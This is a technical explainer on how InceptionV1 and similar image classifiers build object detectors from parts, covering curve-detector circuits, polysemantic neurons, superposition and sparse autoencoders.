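# How convolutional image classifiers build object detectors from parts: evidence from neurons and from dictionary features

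## The network, its units and the question

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce a score for each category of object in its training data. Each layer consists of many small pattern detectors called neurons. Neurons in the early layers respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour. Some neurons in later layers respond to entire objects, such as a car or a dog's head. These detectors form during training, as an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another) to reduce its errors on labelled photographs.

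Researchers can directly study how a car detector forms from edge detectors, because they can inspect every weight in the network. A natural hypothesis is that the network builds objects from parts: edges make curves, curves make wheels, and wheels under windows make a car. This has been hard to test, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a part inside the network. Researchers have disagreed about whether to start from individual neurons or from combinations of neurons that a second learning algorithm picks out.

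### A convolutional layer

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids and produces a new stack, and each grid in a stack is a channel. To compute channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, the layer takes a small window of the incoming stack around that position, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, and adds up the results:

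$$a_k(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}W_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the incoming channels, $(i,j)$ runs over the offsets inside the window, and $b_k$ is a constant. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(z,0)$, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. So a neuron outputs zero when the evidence against its pattern outweighs the evidence for it. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between the layers, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

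The weights $W_{k,c}$ are the same at every position because a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in the others, as Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) explain in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. It therefore makes sense to count a whole channel as one neuron, even though it produces a separate value at each position.

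The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each offset, so a 5×5 window has 25. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when active at that offset, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the later one. The weights can therefore encode how parts are arranged. For example, a neuron with positive weights from a window neuron in the top rows of the grid and from a wheel neuron in the bottom rows would respond to windows above wheels, and much less to the same parts upside down.

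### InceptionV1

Most of the detailed work on the question concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which was built for that year's ImageNet challenge. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled images for training. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network over 144 crops of each picture, and its top five guesses left out the right label for 6.67% of pictures. With one network and one crop, this error rate was 10.07%.

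That makes it a small and old network by current standards. InceptionV1's small size is appealing because a team can go through its roughly 10,000 neurons by hand. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that a team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of them quite well, with about 80% coverage in the earliest layers.

| Layers | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
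| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1, conv2d2 | 56×56 | 64, 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28×28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14×14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7×7 | 832, 1,024 |

The channels in the table add up to about 5,800. The larger count presumably also includes the network's internal bottlenecks and output layers. As the grid shrinks, each position covers a larger patch of the photograph, so a neuron in mixed4c can respond to a car, while a neuron in conv2d0 receives input from only a few pixels.

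Each of the nine "mixed" layers splits into four branches that work side by side on the same input. One branch is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single position. Two others use 3×3 and 5×5 windows, and the last takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood, then applies a 1×1 convolution. The layer then stacks the four outputs. In mixed3b, the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels.

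A 5×5 convolution over hundreds of channels takes a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1×1 convolution in front of it as a bottleneck. In mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces the 256 channels from mixed3a to 32 before the 5×5 convolution. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because no single weight joins a mixed3a neuron to a mixed3b neuron on that branch. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product, the expanded weights, as the connection. They acknowledge that this ignores the bottleneck's ReLU.

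About a hundred of the ImageNet categories used in training are kinds of dog, which is why dog detectors appear throughout the network. During training, Szegedy and colleagues also attached extra classifiers to mixed4a and mixed4d to push the middle of the network towards distinguishing categories, then removed them afterwards. These classifiers may be part of why neurons for whole objects appear well before the last layer.

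### Edges, parts, objects

The expectation that such networks detect edges first, then parts, then objects is older than InceptionV1. Lee and colleagues trained a different type of network on unlabelled images and reported that its three layers learned edge detectors, object parts and objects. The training included a penalty that kept most units inactive most of the time, and without it the first layer failed to learn oriented edges.

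Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a similar progression in a classifier trained with labels. They traced strong activations back down the network to the pixels that had caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects such as keyboards and dogs in varying poses. To test whether the network represents the same part consistently across pictures, they covered one part, such as the left eye, in five frontal pictures of dogs and measured how much the resulting changes in layer 5 differed between pictures. The score was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random patches, where lower means more consistent. Five pictures is a very small sample, and the gap had nearly disappeared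 by layer 7.

Evidence of this kind shows that simpler features appear in earlier layers than complex ones, but not that the network builds the complex features from the simpler ones. Dog-face neurons in a layer above texture neurons might be assembling faces out of eyes and snouts, or they might be responding to a certain density of fur. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar case. The image patches that most strongly activated one layer 5 neuron seemed to have little in common, but tracing the activation back to the pixels showed that the neuron was responding to the grass behind the objects.

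Other researchers doubted that neurons were the right units to study. The best-known argument is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). To find out what neuron $i$ does, people usually searched for the images $x$ that maximize $\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on $x$, and $e_i$ has a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$, which represents a random mixture of all the neurons. They found that the top images for a random mixture also shared a theme, both for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs, and concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to single neurons in particular.

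That comparison relied on small sets of top images, and people are good at finding themes in such sets. Later work partly reversed the conclusion. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random mixtures of neurons often seem interpretable, but less often than individual neurons do. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that neurons match human concepts more closely than random mixtures do. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a structural reason to expect a difference. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' own axes have a special status in the computation that a random axis lacks. Neurons are therefore more interpretable than random mixtures, but this leaves open whether something else is more interpretable than neurons.

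Other sceptics argued that networks mostly use texture and local structure, or that neurons with clear meanings matter less to performance than neurons without. Olah and colleagues review these objections and remark that the debate lacks words to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

### How to find out what a unit responds to

One of the two main tools researchers use is dataset examples, which are real images that activate a chosen neuron. They show how the neuron responds to the kind of image the network was built for, and a range of them can reveal an unexpected second meaning. The common mistake is to collect only the images that activate the neuron most strongly, which can make a neuron with several meanings seem to have only one. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, avoids this by dividing the range from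 zero to the neuron's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampling images at random from each.

Dataset examples have trouble separating causes from companions. If every strong image contains a dog's head, the neuron may be responding to the head, to the snout alone, or to a kind of fur that only grows on heads. Olah's talk raises exactly these alternatives for neuron 4b:409 (channel 409 of mixed4b). Feature visualization is meant to tell them apart. It starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction increases the neuron's activation:

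$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \sum_{u,v}a_k(u,v)\;-\;R(x)$$

The sum runs over the positions in the neuron's channel. Anything in the final image is there because it raised the activation or because the term $R$ favoured it. For 4b:409, the image showed a snout, eyes and fur roughly in their proper places, which favours the dog-head reading.

The term $R$ is the regularization, meaning anything that pushes the image to look natural. *Feature Visualization* explains that without it, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that strongly excites the neuron but resembles nothing. Researchers can regularize by penalizing fine-grained noise, by jittering and rotating the image at each step, or by steering it with a learned model of real photographs. Stronger steering makes the image more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a detail came from the neuron or from the steering.

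A single optimized image can also mislead when there are no others to compare it with. The image for mixed4a neuron 143 has eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The dataset examples were also consistent with fur texture, and they included a spoon close enough to dog fur in colour and texture. The first image alone would have led a study of parts and wholes to misclassify the neuron as a detector for part of a head.

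### Features, directions and circuits

*Zoom In* united this work in a research programme based on three claims, which Olah and colleagues describe as deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features to form circuits. The third is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues modelled these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

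A feature here is a property of the image that the network represents as a number, such as how closely a patch resembles a wheel. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If $\mathbf{a}(x,y)$ is the list of the layer's activations at a position and $\mathbf{d}$ is a list of weights, one per neuron, the direction's strength there is $\sum_k d_k\,a_k(x,y)$. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the claim about features can hold whether or not neurons are the right units.

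A circuit is a set of features in successive layers together with the weights between them. For two neurons, the connection is the grid $W_{k,c}(i,j)$ from the convolution formula. For a direction $\mathbf{p}$ in the earlier layer and a direction $\mathbf{q}$ in the later one it is

$$w(i,j)=\sum_{k,c}q_k\,W_{k,c}(i,j)\,p_c$$

which is again a small grid of numbers, one for each offset. The network's own weights fix these numbers once someone has chosen $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$. The choosing is the hard part.

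Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the claim about universality. Detectors for curves and a few other simple patterns recur in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. Those patterns are all low-level, so it remains unclear how far a finding about InceptionV1's car detector applies to another network.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons do not have one clear meaning, which makes it harder to choose a unit of analysis. The standard example of such a neuron, called polysemantic, is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimized images from feature visualization contain recognizable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This suggests that the neuron is not responding to some subtle visual property that cat faces and car fronts share. Reports of polysemantic neurons go back at least to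 *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which found neurons near the end of a classifier that respond to a mix of different concepts. The optimized image for one of them was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

Polysemantic neurons make composition especially hard to study. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, as Olah and colleagues point out, and the weight alone does not distinguish them. A strong weight from 4e:55 to some later neuron might carry information about cars or about cats.

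The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of several neurons. If each feature in a layer of four neurons activates a different pair, the layer can hold six features, because there are six possible pairs. Each neuron then responds to three features and looks polysemantic when studied alone. The features can be told apart as long as only one is present at a time. If one feature activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 3 and 4, all four are active, just as they would be for the pairs 1–3 and 2–4. Superposition is therefore most useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images, and when features that share neurons seldom occur together, as is plausibly the case for cars and dogs. A layer with hundreds of neurons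 has room for a very large number of features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are observed to be polysemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the hypothesis from the observation and describes other possible explanations. The network might have fewer features than neurons but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. It might also represent some features non-linearly, or memorize its data without using features in any meaningful sense. A commenter on the post adds that a neuron may track one real concept that the observer doesn't have. For example, someone who didn't know the concept of entropy might see no connection between the things an entropy detector responds to.

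Training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study of a small language model, shows this with a short calculation. It assumes one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron comes on for only one feature, the network gets that case right and must guess among three otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it comes on for two, the network always guesses between two, for a lower loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

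Rotating the axes will recover all the features if they merely lie along tilted axes, but not if they are in superposition. In superposition there are more features than axes, so recovering them all takes a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary from another network's activations. Bricken and colleagues approximate each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of dictionary directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$:

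$$\mathbf{x}\approx\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}_d+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

The matrix $W_e$ (the encoder) works out how strongly each entry is present, and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ (the decoder) rebuild the activations from those strengths. Training adjusts all of these together to minimize

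$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active entry. The penalty makes the problem solvable because, with more entries than neurons, infinitely many combinations would reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, and the penalty selects one that uses few entries. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each $\mathbf{d}_i$ at one, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

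In a convolutional network, each image position supplies its own $\mathbf{x}$, so one photograph yields 196 of them in mixed4b. A dictionary feature has a strength at every position, just as a neuron does, and researchers can make dataset examples and feature visualizations for it in the same way. For the 96 neurons on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, Gorton used a dictionary of 768 entries, eight times the number of neurons. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. He used $k=32$ and a dictionary 16 times the width of the layer. This rule removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but researchers still have to choose $k$.

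The autoencoder's training does not involve the network's later layers, so a dictionary can reconstruct a layer well from directions that the rest of the network does not use. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also deliberately avoided the most powerful dictionary-learning methods, because those might recover information that the network itself cannot access.

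### What would count as an answer

The claim that the network builds cars from wheels and windows must be falsifiable. A good account needs units with one meaning each, because if the wheel unit also responds to cats, it is unclear what the car detector takes from it. The connections must also be readable by a person. The wheel unit should have strong positive weights to the car detector at offsets where wheels belong, with only a manageable number of other large weights left unexplained. Finally, the account must show that changing these units or connections has the predicted effect. If the car detector uses the wheel unit, silencing that unit should weaken the response to cars and leave the response to dogs mostly unchanged.

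These requirements are close to the ones Bricken and colleagues set for a useful decomposition. They require that people can say when each feature is active, that its effects on later layers fit that description, and that the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. The last requirement is easy to forget when the evidence consists of a few circuits, because an account might be right about one car detector and still leave most of the layer around it unexplained.

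Neurons are the easiest place to start because they and the weights between them are already part of the network. Studying them requires no further training, and they can't be artefacts of the method used to find them. However, many neurons, such as 4e:55, respond to several unrelated things. Single dictionary features are meant to solve this problem, but they depend on the dictionary's size, its sparsity penalty and the sample of activations used to train it. The case for using them is strong if features for the same part appear under different settings, and if the connections between features are clearer than those between the neurons they replace.

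Another possibility is that the right unit is a group of directions. Curve detectors come in families that cover the full circle of orientations, and orientation varies smoothly, so a dictionary that splits the circle into a dozen entries may draw boundaries that the network doesn't have. Bozoukov plotted the dictionary directions for the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c in two dimensions and found the animal features in a ring around the others. Such plots distort distances, so the ring is only a hint. But if groups are the real units, silencing one member should have little effect because its neighbours would compensate, and a researcher working one feature at a time could wrongly conclude that the part didn't matter.

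## Reading the weights: curve detectors built from lines and edges

The most thorough attempt to explain neurons by their weights concerns ten curve detectors in mixed3b. A network that assembles objects from parts plausibly needs something like a curve detector early on, since parts such as car wheels have round rims. These neurons are also convenient to study. Only a few layers separate them from the pixels, so researchers can follow every connection back to the image, and they can easily draw as many test curves as they need. Olah's team at OpenAI expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months.

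### From pixels to early curves

The weights of the first layer, conv2d0, connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image, so researchers can display them as small pictures. Most show one of two kinds of detector. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one colour on one side and a roughly complementary colour on the other. Gabor filters have parallel stripes of positive and negative weights and respond to edges at the angle of the stripes. Both kinds are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks. The OpenAI team suspects this is because the training signal barely reached the earliest layers, since the network predates the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

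A single Gabor filter detects an edge only at some offsets, where the light side of the edge falls on a positive stripe. Nearly every filter has a partner with the signs reversed, which covers the cases that the first one misses. The next layer, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution that combines the two at each position. Its "complex Gabor" neurons have positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation and from their sign-reversed partners. Leaving constants aside, if one filter's total is $z$, its partner's total is $-z$, and after the ReLU they add up to

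$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=|z|$$

A complex Gabor therefore responds to an edge at its angle whichever side is darker.

In conv2d2 the windows are 3×3, so the arrangement of the inputs starts to matter. About a quarter of the neurons respond to a single longer line, and others respond to tiny curves, corners, or lines that spread apart. The tiny curves are chains of short edge segments whose angle turns a little from one to the next. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that line detectors also have positive weights from colour changes across the line, in every hue, and negative weights from colour changes along it. Any colour difference between the two sides of the line therefore raises the activation, almost regardless of which two colours they are, which helps explain why the optimized images for lines and curves have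 such garish colours.

Two other kinds of conv2d2 neuron contribute to the later curve detectors. One responds to nested arcs with the same orientation and increasing radius, which probably helps the later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. The other responds to a line with short strokes at right angles to it, like the teeth of a comb. The first detectors for a single plain arc, called early curve detectors, appear in mixed3a. They are imperfect because each also responds weakly to the same arc rotated by 180 degrees.

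### The weights between an early curve and a full one

The ten detectors in mixed3b respond most strongly to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, and they don't have this flaw. Their main inputs are the early curve detectors and the line detectors of mixed3a. Each connection is a 5×5 grid of expanded weights, and *Zoom In* shows the grid between an early and a full curve detector of the same orientation. Its strong positive weights form the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects. The weights around them are small and negative, or close to zero.

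This detects curves because an early detector is active wherever its short arc would be tangent to a longer one. The full detector adds up the early detector's activations at all the places where a long arc would produce them. A complete arc activates the early detector at all of those places, while a short piece of curve activates it at only one or two.

The window is small compared with the circle. The 28 positions of mixed3a span an image 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart and the outermost centres in a 5×5 window are 32 pixels apart. That is about a twelfth of the circumference of a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, though the early detectors at the ends also take in some of the image outside the window. The curve's direction changes little over so short a stretch, which is presumably why a single early detector can match it at every point. Olah and colleagues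 did find traces of the change in the positive weights, which are often stronger at one end of the arc when the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the full detector's. The stronger end is the one that the early detector fits better.

The full detector has negative weights from an early detector of the opposite orientation at every point along the arc. This would explain why it doesn't share the early detectors' flaw of also responding to curves rotated by 180 degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early detector's activation is 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and that the full detector weights the matching early detector by +1 and the opposite one by −1. The right curve then gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The opposite curve gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

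### Why the weights rotate

If the same grids are displayed for a full detector turned by 90 degrees, the arcs of positive and negative weights turn by 90 degrees as well. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Write the full detector's total as a sum over early orientations $\phi$ and offsets $p$:

$$s_\theta=\sum_{\phi}\sum_{p}W_{\theta,\phi}(p)\,a_\phi(p)$$

Now rotate the image about the centre of the window by some rotation $R$. The activation that early detector $\phi$ had at offset $p$ moves to the detector for the rotated orientation $R\phi$, at the rotated offset $Rp$. The full detector for $R\theta$ will have the same total on the rotated image as the one for $\theta$ had on the original if

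$$W_{R\theta,R\phi}(Rp)=W_{\theta,\phi}(p)$$

From one curve detector to another at a different orientation, each early detector is replaced by its rotated counterpart, and the grid of weights turns by the same angle. Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance, which means that transforming the image has the same effect as swapping the neurons. Convolution makes InceptionV1 equivariant to shifts, but nothing in the network's design requires equivariance to rotation. The network learned this in training, presumably because curves occur at all angles in photographs and the same way of detecting them works at every angle.

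A researcher who understands one detector more or less understands its rotated copies, which saves a lot of work. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the simplification for the curve circuits at a factor of 50.

The copies are only approximate. The four curve detectors in the published diagram are 90 degrees apart, and Olah and colleagues chose them for their clean weights and even spacing. These are also the easiest rotations to match, because a square grid maps exactly onto itself only under quarter turns. At other angles, the equation can hold only approximately. Families can also have gaps, and one member may have slightly different connections from the rest. The ten curve detectors leave two wide gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly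 fill these gaps, as do extra curve features later found with a sparse autoencoder.

Olah and colleagues tested the idea by training a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it. But in the layer corresponding to mixed3b, it learned families of curve detectors, object-boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur, much like those in the original. The design guaranteed rotated families of some kind, but not that they would detect curves or parted fur, so this counts as a successful prediction, though a qualitative one.

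### From curves to circles

The curve detectors serve as parts of detectors for other shapes. A circle detector has positive weights from curve detectors of many orientations, each at the offset where its arc would lie on the circle. A detector for what the OpenAI team calls an evolute instead combines arcs that bend away from the middle. Spiral and S-curve detectors combine arcs in other ways. Rotating a circle leaves it unchanged, so the circle detector is insensitive to orientation even though it is built from orientation-specific curve detectors.

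The same construction recurs at several sizes. Small curves from conv2d2 form a small circle detector in mixed3a, medium curves from mixed3a form an evolute detector in mixed3b, and large curves from mixed3b form large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a. As with cars, parts in a particular arrangement make a whole, although each whole here is still a plain geometric shape.

In mixed4a, shape detectors start to become hard to distinguish from object detectors. The OpenAI team treats neuron 4a:406 as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. It could be mistaken for a detector of upward-facing curves with odd secondary responses at two other angles, but its dataset examples are the tops of cups and pans, photographed at a slant. The team acknowledges that calling such a neuron a shape detector or an object detector is a matter of judgement.

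### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

The analysis so far depends on the labels being correct. If the "curve detectors" respond to something else, an arc of positive weights between them has no clear meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the label, four based on how the neurons respond and three based on how they connect.

The first evidence comes from feature visualization. Images optimized to activate the neurons show curves, even when the procedure must produce several different images. If the neurons responded about equally to a second kind of pattern, some of the images should have shown it.

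The second argument rests on dataset examples. For neuron 3b:379, the total before the ReLU averages about −200, and the neuron is active in only 11% of cases. The OpenAI team sampled images at random across the whole range of totals, including the negative ones. The highest totals came from curves at the expected angle. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and totals near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle, as the inhibitory weights would suggest.

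Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly were clocks, so the team also had to rule out that it was a clock detector. For each image, they multiplied the activations in mixed3a by the weights to 3b:379 to find how much each earlier neuron contributed, then made an optimized image from the result. The contributions came from the curves in the pictures.

Then one member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The sample contained equal numbers from each band of activation. The labels matched the activations well, with nearly all the clear curves at the strong end. But strong activations are very rare, so a neuron could produce this result even if most of its activations were responses to other things. The team therefore weighted each band by its contribution to the neuron's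 average output, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

That leaves 45%, which is a lot for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves. The team attributes it to noise and labelling mistakes. The contribution images revealed faint curves in many pictures that the labeller had marked as unrelated, and the labeller had begun to see after-images after looking at hundreds of arcs. The team may well be right, but using the neuron's own inputs to correct the human labels makes it harder for the test to show that the neuron responds to anything besides curves. A second labeller would have been a useful check.

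The third argument uses drawn curves, which avoid the problem because whoever draws a curve knows its angle and radius. The team varied both and recorded each neuron's activation for every combination. The drawings that activated a neuron most had an angle and curvature similar to those in its optimized image, and they produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference. Tighter curves activated each neuron over a wider range of angles, which makes sense because a tight curve passes through more directions in the same space. A straight edge produced a partial response in a narrow band of angles.

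To test whether the neurons respond to anything with roughly the right slope, the team also drew angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. A neuron responded when either line matched a tangent of its curve, and most strongly when both nearly did. When the team rounded off the corner in stages, the strongest response rose at each stage. The neurons respond to pieces of a curve, as expected from a sum over tangents, but they respond more strongly to a smooth arc than to its straight approximation.

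In the drawings, changes in angle or radius too small for a person to notice could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The OpenAI team found the same fragility in other families of neurons, as early as the Gabor neurons of conv2d1. So the curve detectors respond to curves in general, but any single response is less dependable than you would expect from the arcs in their weights.

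For the fourth argument, the team rotated photographs that activated one detector. The detector's activation fell gradually on both sides of its preferred angle, in a bell shape, and the detector for the next orientation became active in its place. This supports the claim that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, an assumption behind the algebra of rotating weights.

The last three arguments come from the weights. First, the connections into the curve detectors form a recognizable method for detecting curves, and none of the larger weights suggests a second cause of activation. Second, curves would be useful to the neurons that take strong input from the curve detectors, such as the circle and spiral detectors. Third, a person can write the weights from scratch. Olah and colleagues concede that all seven arguments together could still miss a rare second stimulus.

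### The hand-built replica

The seventh argument is the most demanding because building a curve detector by hand requires turning a description such as "the early curves excite the later ones along the tangent" into specific weights for every connection. If any step is missing, the detector will fail.

The OpenAI team did this for the whole path from pixels to curves. According to Olah, the replica covers hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. The program followed the hypothesized algorithm and copied no values from InceptionV1. Gabor filters combine into simple line detectors, these combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and the line and early curve detectors combine into full curve detectors. At each step, the weights are positive along the tangent of the shape being detected, and the pattern rotates with the shape's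 orientation. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that it was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at the time.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial neurons with the originals by showing both the same drawn curves. It reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Neurons that fit this description could respond most strongly at the correct orientations and still be tuned too broadly, respond too weakly, or be wrong about very tight curves. The artificial neurons also handled colours and textures less well than the originals, which shows that the algorithm leaves out some of what the original neurons do.

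Even so, the replica detects curves with only the connections that the explanation calls for, so the explanation describes a method that works. This counts against the worry that a researcher might see an arc of positive weights and invent an explanation for it, while connections that nobody had examined detected the curves. The result doesn't show that InceptionV1 relies on that method alone, because different sets of weights can give similar responses to drawings of curves. Olah mentioned a stricter test in the same interview, which is to replace part of a trained network with a hand-written replica. The later layers would then receive the replica's output on real photographs, with their colours and textures.

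### What the weights leave out

As expanded weights, the 5×5 grids leave out the ReLU in the 32-channel bottleneck between mixed3a and mixed3b. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe how to compute such expanded weights in general: take gradients through the network, after replacing each non-linear step with the closest linear one. If $U$ holds the weights into the bottleneck and $V$ the weights out of it, then, for one offset and without the constants, the network computes the left-hand side below and the expanded weights give the right-hand side:

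$$\sum_{m=1}^{32}V_{k,m}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c U_{m,c}\,a_c\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_c\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{32}V_{k,m}U_{m,c}\Big)a_c$$

The two sides are equal when all 32 totals inside the ReLU are positive. A channel with a negative total contributes nothing in the network but still contributes to the expanded version.

The error is sometimes large, as in Voss and colleagues' example of neuron 3b:345, which detects the boundaries of objects. It has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors facing in both directions. These detectors respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. A neuron two layers back that responds to fine texture excites the detectors facing one way and inhibits those facing the other. In the expanded weights the two effects cancel, so the texture neuron seems to have no influence on the boundary detector, although its influence is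 strong. The inputs to the complex Gabors would also cancel, because without the ReLUs $|z|$ becomes $z-z$, which is zero.

No one has found such cancellation in the curve circuit. The tests with drawn and rotated images ran on the real network with every ReLU in place, so they would have revealed a badly wrong account of what the neurons respond to. They are much weaker evidence about whether any particular grid is accurate.

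A larger gap is that many of the weights remain unexplained. Each full curve detector receives a 5×5 grid from all 256 channels of mixed3a, or 6,400 expanded weights. The diagram of one matching and one opposite early detector covers 50 of them. Researchers usually start with the strongest connections and stop when the rest become too small and too numerous to follow. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights, and that polysemantic neurons suggest it could be a lot. There is also no settled explanation for why curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles. The spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces might have encouraged this during training, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds lines.

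Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested the practice of choosing connections by the size of their weights. They took 60 random channels from each of several ImageNet classifiers, including an Inception network, and deleted most of the connections leading to each channel. They then measured how well the channel's activations on 2,000 images correlated with its original activations. Keeping the connections with the largest weights preserved the activations less well than keeping those that scored highest on any of three gradient-based measures, which estimate how much the channel's response depends on each connection.

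In a long circuit, a connection can have a large weight and still matter little, because the only route from it to the target passes through a tiny weight further on. Only the bottleneck lies between mixed3a and mixed3b, so weight size is a better guide to a connection's importance there than it would be over five layers. Even there, a large weight from a neuron that is seldom active has little effect on most images.

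In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues place curve detectors on the border between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as faces. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes that curve detectors are easy to expect. Biologists had already found curve-detecting cells in the visual cortex of animals, and it is easy to guess how edges might make a curve. A method that works only when researchers already know the answer would be of limited use. High-low frequency detectors partly address this concern, because the OpenAI team had not predicted them. The team found fifteen in mixed3a while cataloguing the layer. Much of the detectors' input reduces to two groups of neurons, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, with positive weights from each group on opposite sides of the window. These weights also rotate with the detector. In hindsight, the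 detectors make sense as a cue for where a sharp object ends and a blurred background begins.

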